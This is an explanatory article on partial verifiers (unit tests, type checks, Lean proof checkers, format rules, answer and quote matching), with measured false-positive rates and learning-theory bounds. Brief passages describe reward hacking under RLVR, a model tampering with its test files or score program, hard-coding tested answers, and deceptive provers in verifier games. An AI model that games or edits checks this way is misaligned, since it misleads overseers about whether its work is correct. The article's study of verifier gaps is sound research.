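# Partial verifiers: checks that correct outputs pass and some wrong outputs also pass

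## What a partial verifier is

A partial verifier is a check that tests some, but not all, of the conditions a correct output must meet. Unit tests, the most familiar case, run a program on a few chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. A program that fails is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on inputs nobody tried. Type checks, format rules and checks that a quotation matches its source are also partial verifiers. Software engineers have used such checks for decades, and developers of language models now use them to select a model's outputs and to train the model, because an automatic check costs far less than paying a person to read every output. In both uses, a wrong output that passes counts as a success.

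### Correctness as a list of conditions

Take a task and write down everything that an output must satisfy to be correct. The output is correct if every condition on the list holds, and wrong if even one fails. A partial verifier tests part of the list, and the part it tests does not guarantee the rest. (Sometimes a few conditions do entail all the others, and then a check on those few is a full check.)

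For example, the *Insertion Sort* chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook on machine-checked proof, defines a sorting function as correct if its output is in order and is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same items, each the same number of times. For the input [3, 1, 2], a check that tests only the order would pass the correct output [1, 2, 3], but it would also pass [1, 2], [7], and the empty list, which is sorted by definition. A check that tests only the permutation condition would pass a function that returns its input unchanged.

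The order condition is also easier to establish. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) reports on groups of non-experts who tried to verify sorting routines with a tool that proves programs correct. Every group with a consistent specification could prove that the output was sorted, but the permutation condition gave them the most trouble. Checks used in practice probably also tend to cover the conditions that are easy to state and test.

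Even a formal proof check can be a partial verifier, because a proof establishes only what the specification states. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected some 12,500 formal specifications for tasks in which a language model writes a program and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets its specification. They inspected a random sample of the specifications they had translated from one formal language to another, and found a few that admitted trivial solutions. Some had lost conditions in translation. In others, the people who wrote the original specification had left out part of what the plain-language description asked for. The team also used a language model to screen for an extreme case, in which the translation replaces a demanding condition with "true", which every program satisfies.

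### Soundness and completeness

For a given task and check, every possible output belongs to one of three groups. Correct outputs meet all the conditions. Accepted errors meet all the tested conditions but fail at least one untested condition. Rejected outputs fail at least one tested condition. The gap is the set of all accepted errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides outputs in the same way and calls the accepted errors hacks; other papers call them false positives. The groups are the same for every model, though one model may produce accepted errors constantly and another hardly ever.

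A partial verifier's rejection proves that an output is wrong, but its acceptance means only that the output failed none of the conditions tested. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verifiability in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* and describe accepted outputs as merely "non-falsified".

In standard terms, a verifier is sound if it accepts only correct outputs and complete if it accepts every correct output (Barr, Harman and colleagues, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*). An ideal partial verifier is complete but unsound. It is complete because it tests only conditions that every correct output meets, and unsound because some wrong outputs meet them too. Bertrand Meyer notes in *Communications of the ACM* that either property is trivial to obtain alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and a check that accepts everything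 is complete.

Some writing on program analysis swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, calls a code-analysis tool complete when it finds every violation of a rule, and sound when it raises no false alarms. Tretmans (1996), in *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems*, calls a test suite sound if every conforming implementation passes it, and exhaustive if only conforming implementations pass. An ideal partial verifier is therefore unsound by the definition above but "sound" by both of these. Tretmans also gives a reason to settle for a partial verifier, which is that in almost all practical cases, a test suite that passed every conforming implementation and no others would be infinitely large.

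The confusion arises because soundness depends on which claim is being checked. Yannis Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, explains soundness as the property that an analysis's claims are true. Soundness therefore rules out accepted errors if the claim is "this output is correct", and false alarms if the claim is "this output has a fault". Meyer makes the same point with a bank that declines a legitimate card payment. The bank's check is incomplete for someone whose aim is to stop fraud, but unsound for the customer, who regards the card as a means of payment.

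Prover-verifier games need both completeness and soundness. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapts these games from the theory of interactive proofs. A trusted but weak verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, using a message from a powerful but untrusted prover. The prover has an incentive to get a "yes" whatever the right answer is. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the right answer is "yes". Soundness means that no prover can convince it when the right answer is "no". Without soundness, a prover can win with a false argument, so the verifier's "yes" is not reliable. In the paper's experiments, verifiers trained only with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, while those trained in the game learned a robust rule.

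"No prover" covers every message that anyone could construct, including messages that no existing model would produce. Later work on language models dropped the exact standard as impractical for neural networks. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) requires only that the helpful prover be correct with high probability and that the verifier resist a limited set of attacks that stay close to honest solutions.

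### Error rates and the accepted-error share

A verifier is sound only if every output it passes is correct, so a partial verifier is not sound. How often it passes wrong outputs in practice depends on what the model tends to produce. For example, a model's outputs on one task might divide as follows.

| Group | Passes the check | Correct | Share of the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | yes | yes | 20% |
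| Accepted errors | yes | no | 10% |
| Rejected outputs | no | no | 70% |

The false positive rate is the fraction of wrong outputs that the check accepts. Here 80% of all outputs are wrong and 10% are both wrong and accepted, so the rate is 10/80, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the fraction of correct outputs that the check rejects, which is zero here. The accepted-error share, q, is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. The check accepts 30% of all outputs, so q is 10/30, or one third.

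The check catches seven of every eight wrong outputs, yet one in three of the outputs it passes is wrong. At a fixed false positive rate, this wrong share of passing outputs, q, grows as the model gets weaker. If the model were correct only 2% of the time and the false positive rate stayed at 12.5%, q would rise to about 86%.

Measurements show the same effect. Xu and colleagues checked programs written by Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, against the public tests that come with two collections of programming problems. On CodeContests, the tests rejected 91% of the wrong programs, and 21% of the programs that passed were wrong. On TACO, the tests rejected almost as large a share of the wrong programs, 88%, but 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. Most of the difference arises because the model wrote correct programs less often on TACO. If the rates pool all the samples, about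 a quarter of its CodeContests programs were correct, compared with about 6% of its TACO programs. A weaker check can do as badly on problems that are easier than TACO's. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the check covered only the answer's format and the permitted values. It rejected 35% of the wrong answers, and 73% of the answers that passed were wrong.

The check's verdicts alone are not enough to compute these rates. Computing q requires an oracle, a trusted judgment of full correctness, and oracles are usually impractical to apply to every output. Software testers use "oracle" more loosely. Barr and colleagues call any procedure that accepts or rejects a program's behavior a test oracle, and they call the one that is always right the "ground truth". Xu and colleagues had ground-truth labels for their analysis but withheld them from training, where a developer would normally have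 none.

The zero false negative rate in the example is a simplification. Real checks also reject some correct outputs, often because they test a condition that correctness doesn't require. A checker that compares answers as strings, for example, may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Most of these were rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, and calculating the false negative rate would also require the number of correct responses that passed. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, so that they can isolate the effect of accepting wrong ones, and the 20/10/70 example uses the same assumption.

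### Three levels of optimization pressure

In the simplest use of the check, the model answers once, and the check either releases the answer or blocks it. In the example, a user receives a correct output 20% of the time, a wrong one 10% of the time, and nothing 70% of the time. Without the check, 80% of the answers would have been wrong, so even a partial verifier is a large improvement here, provided that the user can accept getting no answer so often.

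With resampling, the model draws new outputs until one passes, which takes 3.3 draws on average. Every user now receives an answer instead of a blank, and two-thirds of these answers are correct. The chance that a user gets a wrong answer rises from 10% to 33%, even though the check and q haven't changed.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, goes further and changes the model. The model produces outputs, the check gives each one a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and training adjusts the model so that outputs with high reward become more probable. The term, as Gupta and Joshi recount, arrived with a training recipe called Tülu 3, which put an automatic check in the place of the learned reward model that earlier training from human feedback had used. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then made the approach popular in combination with an algorithm called Group Relative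 Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and scores each one against its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. In a group of ten that matches the example, two outputs are correct, one is an accepted error and seven are rejected. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each rejected output has an advantage of about −0.65 and each of the three that passed has an advantage of about +1.5. The accepted error therefore receives the same reinforcement as each correct output. When all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

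RLVR's training objective does not distinguish correct outputs from accepted errors. RLVR maximizes the total probability of acceptance, which Moya and colleagues write as p and which is 30% in the example. p would reach 100% whether the model produced only correct outputs or only accepted errors. Filtering and resampling leave q at one third on this task because they don't change the model. Under RLVR, q can rise, fall or stay the same as p increases.

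At all three levels the check is intact and applies the conditions its author wrote to every output. Tampering is a different failure, in which a model changes the check itself. A model with write access to its test files could edit the tests or overwrite the program that computes the score. Gupta and Joshi list such access as a source of errors separate from faults in the reference answers, in the extraction of a model's answer and in the checker. A developer can stop tampering by sealing off the test environment, but wrong outputs that the check accepts would still pass.

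## What tests, type checks, format rules and quote matching leave unchecked

A partial verifier accepts wrong outputs that violate only the conditions it doesn't check, and those conditions vary widely by type of check. Unit tests cover a program's behavior on a few inputs. A type check covers every input but often verifies only what kind of value the program returns. A proof checker covers everything in a formal statement but misses any requirement the statement omits. Format rules and quote matching check an output's text but not its meaning.

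### Unit tests

A program that passes its unit tests may still not meet its requirements. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists what the inference from one to the other depends on, namely the behaviors the tests cover, the validity of the expected results, and the environment in which the tests run. Researchers in automated program repair call a patch (a proposed change to existing code) "plausible" if it passes the tests, and "correct" only if it does what the software requires.

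Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Coverage can overstate what a suite checks because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a test can execute a line without checking its effect. For example, a test of a function that withdraws money from an account might check the receipt but not the new balance.

The best-known measurement of what small test suites miss comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023). It used a tool called EvalPlus to add tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks that was then a common measure of a language model's programming ability. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. For each task, ChatGPT read a reference solution and wrote about 30 inputs meant to exercise difficult cases. EvalPlus generated about 1,000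 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It then ran the program being tested and the reference solution on the inputs and compared the results. For about half of the tasks, the researchers also specified which inputs were valid, so that a program would not fail for mishandling an input that the task had ruled out.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the extended ones, and most of the other 25 models' scores fell too. Of the 145 GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests, 20 failed the extended ones. The extended suite is also finite, so some of the remaining 125 programs may be wrong as well.

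One of the wrong programs, written by ChatGPT, was supposed to return the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. It sorted the items correctly but then converted them into a Python set, which does not preserve order. The items happened to come out in order on the original test inputs, so the program passed, but they came out in the wrong order when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

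The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also cut the extended suite to between 11 and 16 tests per task, using several selection rules. When they kept just enough tests to execute every branch that the full suite reached, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%, so these tests missed most of the faults the full suite caught. When they instead kept tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, GPT-4 scored 78.7% with about 14 tests per task.

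Extra test inputs don't help if the expected result is wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One faulty solution, a function that checks dates, rejected December 31, 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. A test suite that took its expected results from this function would accept a program with the same fault and reject a correct one.

Untested inputs are an especially serious problem for security fixes, because attackers look for them. A patch can block the attack in the test suite and leave the underlying weakness open to a slightly different attack. *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on 353 security tasks, reviews patches in addition to testing them. Two judges scored each patch against a reference patch, and a human expert reviewed the 41 patches on which the scores differed most. Of 100 patches that had passed the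 tests, the expert judged 8 incomplete. The expert did not review the patches on which the judges roughly agreed, so the true share may be higher.

### Qualities that tests do not cover

A test suite normally checks what a program does. It doesn't check whether the code is readable, the documentation is adequate, or the change follows the project's conventions, all of which matter to the people who maintain the software.

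METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, has twice compared test results with human review. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent that could edit files and run commands, passed the developers' tests, which it never saw, in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work.

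Only four of the 15 patches show what the tests missed, because the other 11 had failed them. One of the four had a fault in its core function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. METR's staff, who hadn't written the original code, estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a test-passing patch up to standard.

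The second comparison was larger and used the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that developers often use to test coding agents. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. Because human reviewers disagree with one another, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for that baseline, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

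The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code to not fixing the issue at all. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the agents had one attempt each and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer would. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better.

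How many of these patches count as accepted errors depends on the conditions a correct patch must meet. Of the four test-passing patches from the 2025 review, one had a core function that didn't work, and none was ready to merge. The accepted-error share q was 25% if a correct patch only needs a working core function, and 100% if it must be ready to merge. Anyone reporting how often tests accept wrong code therefore needs to state what counts as wrong, because longer lists of conditions usually produce larger figures.

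Human approval can also miss failures. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Nine produced no significant gain or made the main workload slower. Nearly half changed the software's behavior on inputs that their tests never reached. Some of these differences may be harmless, but neither the tests nor the maintainers' approval shows that they are.

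### Type checks

A type checker verifies, without running a program, that each operation receives the kind of value it needs. For example, it rejects a program that divides a word by a number. Its conclusion holds for every input, not just those in a finite set of tests, but which errors it rules out depends on how much the types specify.

Sometimes a type determines the answer completely. Consider a function that, for any type a, takes a value of type a and returns a value of type a:

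a → a

The function has to work for numbers, text and types that nobody has defined yet, so it cannot examine its input or build a new value of type a. Its input is the only value of type a it has. If the function is total, meaning that it always finishes and returns a result, it must return its input unchanged. This assumes a language in which programs cannot inspect types while they run. So for the task "return the input", this type check is a full check, because no wrong function passes it.

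Most types allow far more wrong functions. The sorting function from the Software Foundations example takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. A function that returns the empty list, one that reverses its input, and one that replaces every item with 7 all have the same type, so they also pass the type check.

Some types guarantee only part of what makes an output correct. A total function that turns a list of a into a list of a, for any type a, can drop, repeat and rearrange items, but it cannot add new ones. It could turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2] but never into [7]. The type guarantees part of the permutation condition and none of the order condition. Philip Wadler's *Theorems for Free!* (1989) gives a general method for deriving such guarantees from a type alone.

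Everyday programs mostly use the looser sort of types, and measurements on model-written code show how many wrong programs still pass. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) used a type system to steer a model as it wrote code. A language model produces a program in small pieces called tokens. The method checks whether the program so far, with the proposed token added, could still be completed as a well-typed program. If not, it discards the token and the model draws another. In one case, a model was about to pass a number to a function that accepts only text. The method blocked this, and the model converted the number to text first.

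The researchers tested this on six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, using TypeScript versions of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from a description, the number that failed to compile fell by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. The share that passed the unit tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, the number of programs that failed to compile fell from 17 to 2, while the pass rate rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

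Correctness improved only slightly because type errors were a small share of the errors. Mündler and colleagues generated four programs for each of 159 HumanEval tasks, or 636 per model. Without the type constraint, about 130 of Qwen's programs failed the tests, and only 17 of these failed to compile. The compiler accepted the other 113, so its false positive rate as a check on correctness was about 87%. By the same calculation, it rejected between 8% and 23% of the wrong programs from each of the six models. With the constraint, about 18% of Qwen's programs that compiled still failed the tests, and the tests probably miss some errors.

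One of the paper's examples shows how a program can pass a type check without being correct. A model had to write a function that returns a number's largest divisor other than the number itself. It wrote a correct search loop but no instruction for the case in which the loop finds nothing. Because the function was declared to return a number, the type constraint forced the model to add something, and it added "return 1". "Return 7" would have been wrong but would also have passed the type check.

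Once the type system rules out a wrong completion, the model often produces the right one. Across both benchmarks, the constraint made 21 of Qwen's failing programs compile, and 15 of those also passed the tests. The constraint helped much more in repairing programs that had failed to compile, where it raised the share of working repairs by a relative 37% on average. A type check is thus most useful where type errors are the main problem, and capable models make few of them in short programs. Mündler and colleagues cite much higher rates of compile errors for harder tasks and less common languages, so a type check would probably catch more there.

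### Proof checkers

Some languages have types that can express that a function returns a sorted permutation of its input, or that a theorem of algebra holds. One is Lean, which is both a programming language and a tool for checking mathematics. In Lean, a theorem's statement is a type, and a proof is a program of that type. A small trusted component called the kernel checks that the proof has the stated type. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms the proof relies on.

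The kernel doesn't check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. Translating a problem from ordinary mathematical language into Lean can lose conditions, as Bursuc and colleagues found with specifications for programs. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such losses in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to evaluate theorem-proving models.

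In the simplest case, the formal statement omits part of the conclusion. One problem in the audit required a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version contained only the inequality. A model that proved it would receive full credit without finding the equality cases.

Contradictory assumptions do more damage, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If a theorem's assumptions cannot all hold, anyone can prove it without solving the actual problem. An early version of a CombiBench problem assumed that a number was the smallest period of a sequence. The translator had written "smallest" in a way that made the assumption impossible to satisfy, so a trivial proof passed.

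A formula that looks obviously correct to a mathematician can mean something different in Lean, and the proof check will not reveal the difference. For example, subtracting natural numbers in Lean has to return a natural number, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Division by zero also returns 0.

To find such faults, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scanned 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The scan produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as a division with no condition that the divisor is nonzero, and some are false alarms. The programs backed 398 findings with a proof that something was wrong. About half of the 398 came from one collection, ProverBench, whose files declared statements as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model could "solve" such a problem by citing the axiom.

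Neither number is an error rate. Several of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of the same collection, so the same fault can appear more than once. The findings also include false statements, which lower scores instead of raising them because no model can prove them. The researchers corrected 20 problems with proven faults, none of which had been provable before. Two models that had solved none of the originals then solved 3 and 2 of the corrected ones. But pass rates fell when the models were tested on a version of the ProofNet collection in which other researchers had repaired statements that were too weak. The two effects can partly cancel, so an overall score may look reasonable while many individual verdicts are wrong.

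In the clearest case, which comes from outside the benchmarks, a system found a valid proof of the wrong statement. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open mathematical problems, which volunteers have been translating into Lean. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version of Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that this version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

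Before version 4.20.0, Lean itself had a bug that let one proof command report success for a theorem that the kernel had not properly checked. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which restores the guarantee that an accepted proof establishes its formal statement, but that statement may still lack a condition that the translator left out.

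A proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong statement, but if the statement is right, an accepted proof covers every input. A person can therefore rule out accepted errors by reading only the statement, which is often a few lines. Reading unit tests is not enough to rule out errors, because the code can still be wrong in behavior the tests don't cover.

### Format rules and answer matching

Format rules test the shape of an output and almost nothing else. Developers often instruct a model to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, using a standard typesetting command, so that a program can find it. A rule that checks only for the box accepts any number inside it. A rule that requires exactly 300 words accepts one word repeated 300 times. On the ZebraLogic puzzles described earlier, a check on the format and the permitted values accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

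Format rules are usually a first step. Answer matching comes next: a program extracts the answer from the box, converts it to a standard form, and compares it with a reference answer. This check is much stronger because it depends on content, but it ignores the reasoning. A lucky guess passes, and so does an argument with two errors that cancel. Gupta and Joshi observe that whether these passes count as accepted errors depends on the designer's intention: they are false positives if the purpose is to reward valid reasoning. The omission can matter a great deal in tasks meant to test reasoning. For instance, a checker for rule-finding puzzles that compares only the predicted labels will accept a list of correct labels with no rule behind it.

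The comparison can also be wrong, because the rules developers add for deciding when two differently written answers are equal can be too loose. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used answer checkers by altering known answers in ways that either certainly preserved or certainly changed their meaning. The correct verdicts were therefore known in advance, and no person had to judge individual cases.

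One of the four checkers compares numbers with a relative tolerance, which allows for rounding. It accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

When an answer is off by one, the left side of the formula equals 1, and the right side reaches 1 when the reference is 10,000. The checker therefore rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward. For example, "10,001" passes when the correct answer to a counting problem is 10,000. When the reference is 1,000,000, the checker accepts every whole number from 999,900 to 1,000,100, including 200 wrong ones. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers at every reference size.

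The faulty checker had an average false positive rate of 16.0% on the 1,287 off-by-one answers for which it returned a verdict, but the rate was 0% for small references and 100% for large ones. This is a systematic error, meaning that it depends on a property of the task or the output rather than on chance, so repeating the check would give the same wrong verdict. The error is harmful because counting problems often have large whole-number answers and off-by-one mistakes are common in them. A developer could fix it by requiring exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number that the problem does not treat as an approximation.

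Xin's audit, a single-author preprint, measures the checkers and not the models, so it doesn't show how often a model's actual answers fall within the tolerance. Other evidence suggests that checks comparing final answers in mathematics rarely accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers accepted by rule-based checkers were correct, so q is at most 1%. The same checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematical answers on average, and about half of the correct answers to general science questions.

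Xin also found that checkers tend to reject correct answers. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, although the lowest figure and one of the higher ones came from two configurations of the same library. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections, and often the only difference was a period at the end. Answer matching therefore lets few wrong answers through on most mathematics problems, though it has occasional large gaps, such as the one above 10,000. It more often errs by rejecting correct answers.

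### Quote matching

When a model makes claims about a document, a developer can require it to quote the passages it relies on. A program then searches the document for the quoted words to confirm that the model didn't make them up. Made-up quotes are a serious problem with language models, and this check catches them reliably and with little compute because it doesn't have to judge meaning.

Quote matching checks only that the quoted words appear in the source. For example, a medical paper might contain the sentence "We found no evidence that the drug reduces mortality." A model could generate the claim that the drug saves lives and support it with the quote "the drug reduces mortality". The quote would pass, even though the paper reports no evidence for the claim. A minimum length or a rule that quotes must be whole sentences would catch this case, but the necessary context may be a paragraph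 away, as when a sentence describes a theory that the author later rejects.

String comparison doesn't test whether a quote keeps its original meaning, whether it supports the claim, or whether the source is right, and someone who relies on the output needs all three. For example, "Patients who took the drug had lower blood pressure" is relevant to the claim that the drug prevents heart attacks, but doesn't establish it, even when quoted in context. A careless implementation may even accept an empty quote, since in most programming languages a search for an empty string succeeds in any document.

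Menick and colleagues at DeepMind described an early system that used the technique, GopherCite, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). GopherCite answered questions and attached a passage from a web page as evidence. The software restricted what the model could write inside a quotation, so the passage always matched the page word for word. Human raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it. The answers met both standards 80% of the time on one set of questions and 67% of the time on a harder set. String matching could not have caught the remaining failures, because the quotes were genuine. The researchers also tried questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and concluded that an answer can have supporting evidence and still be false.

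In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), two language models argued for opposing answers to a question about a story, and a judge who could not read the story had to decide which was right. The software marked a debater's quote as verified if the exact words appeared in the story, which prevented the debaters from inventing evidence. But the debater with the wrong answer could also find real sentences that seemed to help its case, so the judge still had to weigh the quotes, and the opposing debater could point out what a quote left out. Human judges reached the right answer 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. The experiment does not show how much of that improvement came from the quote check rather than the rest of the debate.

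Later work has focused on whether sources support the claims attached to them. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 800 medical questions from seven language models. They used a language model to compare individual statements with the sources cited for them, and doctors checked a sample of its judgments. About 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from their sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The study covered citations in general, not exact quotations, so the 30% figure isn't an error rate for quote matching. It does suggest that a genuine source is weak evidence for a claim unless a person or another model has compared the two.

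That comparison requires judging meaning, which quote matching was meant to avoid. A developer can use a second language model to make the comparison, but that model makes errors too. Exact matching is still useful because it ensures that the second model assesses words that actually appear in the source, and it shows where in the source to look.

### The checks compared

The table lists what a pass establishes for each kind of check and a wrong output that would pass. The measurements use different tasks and different definitions of "wrong", so they can't be used to rank the checks.

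| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves unchecked | A wrong output that passes | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Expected results on the chosen inputs | Other inputs, readability, documentation, often speed and security | A sorting step that a later conversion to a set undoes | Liu and colleagues: 20 of GPT-4's 145 passing programs failed a larger suite |
| Type check | The right kind of value for every input | Which value of that kind comes out, unless the type determines it | A sorting function that always returns the empty list | Mündler and colleagues: by their figures, the compiler rejected 8% to 23% of wrong programs |
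| Proof checker | The formal statement holds | Whether the statement means what its author intended | A proof of an inequality, without the required cases of equality | Ammanamanchi and colleagues: 398 proven faults in 13 overlapping versions of five collections |
| Format rule | The output has the required shape | Nearly all of the content | A box with the wrong number in it | Xu and colleagues: a format and value check accepted 65% of wrong puzzle answers |
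| Answer matching | The final answer equals the reference, under the checker's rules | The reasoning, and differences that the rules ignore | 10,001 when the answer is 10,000 | Xin: one of four checkers accepted every off-by-one answer from 10,000 upward |
| Quote matching | The words occur in the source | Context, support for the claim, truth of the source | "The drug reduces mortality", cut from a sentence that denies it | Menick and colleagues: 20% to 33% of answers with genuine quotes fell short |

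## How many wrong outputs pass a check

For a small enough task, a person can count the wrong outputs that pass. In the sorting example, with the input [3, 1, 2], there are 40 possible lists of at most three items that use only the values 1, 2 and 3: one empty list, 3 lists with one item, 9 with two and 27 with three. Only [1, 2, 3] is correct.

| Conditions checked | Lists that pass | Accepted errors |
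|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 39 |
| In order | 20 | 19 |
| In order, with three items | 10 | 9 |
| In order, with the same items as the input | 1 | 0 |

The order check accepts 19 wrong outputs, including the empty list, [2], [1, 3] and [2, 2, 2]. Requiring three items rules out the first three but not [2, 2, 2]. Adding a condition can only reduce the number of wrong outputs that pass or leave it unchanged. As Wu and colleagues point out, the same holds for unit tests, provided the set of programs stays fixed and each test gives the same result every time.

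A check can reject nearly all wrong outputs and still accept many. With ten distinct values instead of three, there are about 11 billion lists of at most ten items. The order check rejects more than 99.99% of them but accepts 184,755 wrong ones. These counts also depend on which outputs one considers possible. If the lists could contain any whole number, infinitely many wrong lists would pass.

### How many tests it takes

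Nobody can list every program that a model might write, but a short probability argument limits how many wrong ones pass a set of random tests. Suppose there are N wrong programs, and each gives a wrong result on at least a fraction e of all inputs. A tester picks k inputs at random, independently of one another. A given wrong program passes one test with probability at most 1 − e, and all k tests with probability at most (1 − e)^k. Adding this up over the N programs, the expected number of wrong programs that pass every test is at most

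N(1 − e)^k

The programs may resemble one another, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent.

If a million wrong programs each fail on at least 10% of inputs, 175 tests bring the expected number that pass every test below 0.01, so the chance that any of them passes every test is below 1%. If the programs fail on only 1% of inputs, this takes about 1,833 tests. The number of programs matters much less than their failure rate, since a billion wrong programs at the 10% failure rate would require 241 tests, only 66 more than a million would.

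The same calculation is a basic result in the theory of machine learning. A learning algorithm looks for a rule, called a hypothesis, that fits all the labeled examples it receives, but the hypothesis may still fail on new ones. In software terms, the hypothesis is a program and the examples are its tests. Blumer and colleagues showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the examples also learns efficiently to predict the labels of new ones.

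Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* (1994) proves a version that depends only on the number of hypotheses. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that a particular bad hypothesis fits m random examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that any bad one in a set H does so is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, where |H| is the size of the set. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

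m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

For a million hypotheses, a 10% error rate and a 1% risk, this gives 185 examples. The survivor formula gives 175, and the difference comes from a simplification in the algebra.

The name refers to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Length matters because there are fewer short programs than long ones. A program of 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, and there are 2^1000 strings of that length. If all of them were candidates, it would take about 6,600 random tests to rule out, with 99% confidence, every one that fails on at least 10% of inputs. Most of these strings are not working programs, so fewer tests are needed, but the formula doesn't give the number.

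The bound can be useful even when the number of candidates is enormous. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an online textbook, considers rules that combine 30 yes-or-no variables with "and" and "not". There are about 206 trillion such rules, but 752 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence. If the candidates include every possible function of the 30 variables, the number of examples needed by the same formula rises to about 15 billion. The guarantee is then useless, because only about 1.07 billion different inputs exist.

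The formula depends on the number of programs, not their simplicity, so a million long programs need as many tests as a million short ones. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that the guarantee is relative to the chosen set of hypotheses. A smaller set has a better guarantee, but judging whether it contains a good answer requires prior knowledge.

### When the bound fails

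The bound applies only if the candidates are fixed before the tests are drawn. A model that writes a million programs without information about the tests meets this requirement, even if a developer then keeps only the programs that pass. A programmer who reads the tests first can write a program that looks up the expected result for each tested input in a table and returns an arbitrary answer for any other input. This program is certain to pass any number of tests, but Kearns and Vazirani note that one would not expect it to predict anything.

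The bound still fails if we count every possible table as a candidate. If an input takes n bits and the answer is a single yes or no, a table for k tests takes about (n + 1)k bits. There are about 2^((n+1)k) such tables, and this number grows faster with each added test than (1 − e)^k shrinks. Learning theorists exclude this case by requiring the hypothesis to grow more slowly than the number of examples.

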